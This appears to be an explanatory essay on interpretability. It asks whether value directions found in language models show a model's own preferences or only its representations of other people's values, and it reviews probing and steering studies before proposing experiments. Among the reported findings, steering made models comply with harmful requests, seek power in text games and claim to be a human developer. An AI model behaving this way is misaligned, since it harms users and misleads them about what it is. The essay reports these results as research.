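A model must represent cruelty internally to recognise a cruel message, write a convincing villain or refuse to help a bully. It needs this whether it tends to choose the kind option or the cruel one. A direction that separates cruel texts from kind ones therefore shows that the model can tell them apart, but does not show which it favours.

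Yu and colleagues found directions for all five moral foundations in base models, which are trained only to predict text. To continue a saint's diary and a murderer's confession equally well, such a model has to represent both sets of values, but it doesn't have to prefer either.

### Associations without convictions

Sociologists faced a milder form of this problem, because an embedding describes the associations in a text rather than what its writers believe. Word2vec moves an insult closer to the name of the group it targets even when a newspaper quotes the insult only to condemn it.

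Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, distinguishes two readings of the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. On the weaker reading, a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with how people use the word. On the stronger reading, the pattern of use is the meaning, and people learn it from language. Neither reading is about what people want. Even on the stronger one, a corpus in which "power" often occurs near "glory" shows what "power" means in those texts, but not whether the writers wanted power.

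It is also unclear whose meanings an embedding represents. Word2vec merges every writer's use of a word into one vector. According to Arseniev-Koehler, models that compute a new vector for each sentence still don't fully account for who produced the language, where and why.

Arseniev-Koehler adds that measuring morality as a line limits what a researcher can find, because a word that scores as more good must score as less evil. An axis from power to benevolence has the same limitation, because a model that values neither and a model that strongly values both could each score zero.

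These limits did little harm to Kozlowski and colleagues' study of class, because its subject was associations. They matter more to anyone who wants to predict what a model will do.

### Four things a direction may track

A direction labelled "cruelty" could track at least four things:

| What the direction tracks | When the cruelty score would be high |
|---|---|
| The meaning of a value word | The text is about cruelty, even if it condemns it |
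| The values of a person in the text | The text describes someone who enjoys hurting others |
| A role the model has instructions to play | The model is writing as a sadistic villain |
| The model's default tendency to choose | With no role to play, the model is about to pick the crueller option |

Ordinary contrast pairs mix several properties of an answer. When a model follows an instruction to be kind, its answer contains kind words, portrays a kind speaker, fits the assigned role and usually recommends the kind option. A difference in means between kind and cruel answers includes all four, in unknown proportions.

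### Reading a senator's politics

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) give a clear example of a model representing other people's views. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to generate a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress between 2019 and 2021. The DW-NOMINATE scale uses voting records to score these politicians from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers trained a separate linear probe to predict these scores from the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. This meant 1,024 probes for the Llama model. They tested each probe on politicians left out of its training.

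The best probe in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores. Party membership alone could explain a correlation that high, so it doesn't show that the models place each politician precisely. If the two parties are the same size and don't overlap on the scale, giving every Democrat one score and every Republican another produces a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true scores.

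The prompts contained little besides a name, so the models might also have memorised the published scores. To check this, Kim, Evans and Schein asked the models for statements by 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining. For each model, the average prediction from the 32 best heads had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' political slant. The probes must therefore detect something more general than a memorised list of politicians.

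The probes still detect the politics of whoever the prompt names. The same model produces a liberal score for one senator and a conservative score for another, although its own politics, if it has any, have not changed between prompts. When the models wrote essays about policy, one probe marked the words "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits" as liberal. But a conservative could write those words too, because they report a view without endorsing it.

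Kim, Evans and Schein also used the probe directions to steer the models' completions of statements that began "I believe that". Stronger steering towards the conservative side correlated with more conservative statements, at about 0.6 in Llama and just under 0.4 in the other two models. A direction learned from other people's positions can therefore change the position a model states, but writing "I believe" in a conservative style may use the same ability as imitating a conservative senator. Without steering, the statements leaned liberal on average, and reading them gives more direct evidence of the models' default position than the probes do.

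Researchers can easily mistake a model's representation of an opinion for an opinion the model holds. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) builds vectors from paired left-wing and right-wing statements. It says the difference between the hidden states for each pair captures how a model distinguishes left from right, but then uses the vectors to detect the model's own political opinions. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* is more careful and leaves open how such representations contribute to a model's decisions.

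### Values with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues built two vectors for each Schwartz value to compare how a model usually expresses the value with how it expresses it when asked. The *intrinsic* vector comes from answers the model gave with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The *prompted* vector comes from answers it gave under one of 500 system prompts with an instruction to prioritise the value.

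The two vectors for the same value had a positive cosine similarity, so they overlapped but were not identical. To find out what each one contained beyond the overlap, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other. They then steered a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar they are to the respondent. These are the average increases in the score for the steered value, over ten values and five languages:

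| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers to the same items (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Han and colleagues also wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as tradition and self-direction. Another language model compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. Both kinds of vector made the answers favour the intended value, and across all the tests the prompted vectors were slightly stronger.

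Without the overlap, the prompted vectors kept most of their effect on the questionnaire, but the intrinsic vectors lost most of theirs. One reason is that the prompted vectors also encode a tendency to follow instructions. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten remainders pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering models along the average of these remainders made them more likely to follow instructions in general, including instructions about grammatical gender in a translation and harmful requests.

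A researcher who compares a model told to be benevolent with the same model given no instruction will measure obedience along with benevolence. The persona vector method should have less of this problem, because the model follows an instruction in both conditions.

The intrinsic vectors avoid the instruction, but they don't show which values the model favours. Han and colleagues found intrinsic vectors for both power and benevolence. In a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power made a model seek more power and commit more ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. So the model has usable directions for two values that Schwartz's theory treats as opposites. To find out which one it favours, a researcher has to look at the choices it makes without steering.

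An intrinsic vector may also partly reflect what users asked about. Almost any model is likely to express benevolence when asked about a sick friend, but not when asked about spreadsheets, so the answers that express benevolence probably come from different questions than the answers that don't. Han and colleagues found units in the network that contributed specifically to the intrinsic achievement vector. These units responded to texts about personal projects, effort and setbacks, as we would expect if the topic contributes to the vector.

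### The default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a model's default persona. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, including a consultant and a ghost. They asked each model the same 240 questions in every role and with no role, and averaged the hidden states over the answers for each. The Assistant Axis runs from the average of the roles to the default persona.

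This axis is close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, are at one end of that direction, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other. The default is almost at the consultants' end, but it is closer to the middle on the other main directions.

Steering along the axis changed how the models behaved. When the team told a Qwen model that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When it was steered away from the default, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the default made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious role.

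The axis still doesn't show which values a character has. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the default. The team had a model answer a harmless question in each role, recorded its position on the axis, and then asked for something harmful. Leaving the default makes harmful behaviour more likely, but the correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for at most 27 per cent of the variation.

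The axis can help someone measuring values check whether the model was in its usual character at the time. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near their usual character while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Their position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. A benevolence score taken while a model comforts a distressed user may therefore describe a different character from a score taken while it fixes a program.

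The default character is not completely distinct from a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also steered base models with the axis from the instruction-tuned versions and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". Steering made the continuations describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. The default character seems to draw on helpful human characters that the models had already learned from text. It may be best to think of it as the role that training has made usual. On this view, what a model favours is what it tends to choose when nothing in the prompt calls for another role.

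### How steady are the values that models state?

Researchers can also ask models about their values instead of examining their hidden states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They set each question in 625 contexts, which combined four kinds of pressure at five levels each: economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. This came to about 150,000 questions per model. They then converted the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values.

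The scores for universalism and benevolence hardly changed with the context, while those for power, stimulation and hedonism changed the most. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their scores also shifted slightly, mainly towards hedonism and achievement. Reasoning made the models about 12 per cent less sensitive to context overall, but more sensitive to risk.

Some values may look less steady than others partly because of the questionnaire. In the results for two small models, the power score changes in steps of about a sixth and the stimulation score in steps of an eighth, while the universalism and benevolence scores change more gradually. This suggests that only a few questions measure power and stimulation, so one changed answer shifts either score a lot. These two values would then look less steady even if the model's answers varied equally on every topic.

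A value that is steady across situations may still change when someone asks the model to change it. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift each value in the two small models, and counted a shift as effective if it was comparable to a typical difference between countries. Prompting effectively shifted benevolence in both models but did not effectively shift tradition in either. In one of the models, further training did not effectively shift tradition either.

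*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that prompting changed some of the models' political positions but not others. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. But no prompting technique changed their positions on the blockade of Qatar or the treatment of Palestinians.

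Even an answer that never changes may reflect knowledge rather than preference, because a model can learn that benevolence is the approved answer. The survey results are consistent with this, since the closed models were on average nearly twice as far from the average person's values as people typically are. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because training data and human feedback favour positively framed, socially approved values. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *VALUEFLOW* that fixed questionnaires test what models know about values rather than the values they express.

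### Tests that could separate the four

An experiment can separate a described person's values from the model's own choice by making them disagree. It could have three steps:

1. Write stories about a person who is clearly generous or clearly selfish.
2. After each story, give the model an unrelated decision of its own, such as how to divide a budget. Vary the stakes, so that the model leans towards the generous option in some decisions and the selfish one in others.
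3. Just before the model answers, record the hidden state's score on a generosity axis and the probability of the generous option.

Asking the same question many times and sorting the answers wouldn't work, because the same prompt produces the same hidden state each time, whichever answer the model then happens to give. The comparison has to be between different decisions. Suppose the average scores on the axis are these:

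| | Model leans generous | Model leans selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Story about a generous person | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Story about a selfish person | -0.5 | -0.7 |

Changing the person in the story moves the score by 1.3, while changing the model's own leaning moves it by only 0.2, so this axis mostly tracks the person in the story. If the researcher had tested only the cases where the person and the model's leaning match, the scores would have been 0.8 and -0.7, and the difference of 1.5 could easily have been mistaken for a measure of the model's own generosity.

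The experiment can vary the wording and the role in the same way. Some stories could use the word "generous" only to mock it, and others could show generosity without naming it. The system prompt could assign a generous role, a ruthless one or none. This adds many combinations, but Zhang and colleagues used 625 contexts, so a design of this size is practical. The cases with no role test whether the axis tracks the model's default values. If the axis predicts choices only when the system prompt assigns a role, it tracks the role instead.

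A choice between fixed options is also easier to score than free text. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, and the ratings switched between support and opposition 48 per cent of the time. This fell to 29 per cent when the models ranked texts against one another instead.

Steering can test the same distinction. After each story, the researcher asks the model what the person in it would do and what the model itself would choose, steering along the same direction for both questions. If only the prediction about the person changes, the direction represents other people's values. If both answers change, the model may use the same direction for both, and a score on it won't show whose values it reflects. Researchers could test the political probes the same way, by comparing how steering changes a model's guess about a senator's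 vote with how it changes the policy the model recommends.

In a stricter test, researchers would train one copy of a model to make generous choices and another to make selfish ones, using decisions that never mention generosity. They would then confirm that both copies still recognise generosity in other people. An axis that tracks the meaning of generosity should give the same texts similar scores in both copies, while one that tracks the tendency to choose generously should give different scores just before the copies make their own decisions. If those scores don't differ, the training may have changed the copies' choices through some other direction, and the axis would then miss a real difference in what they favour.
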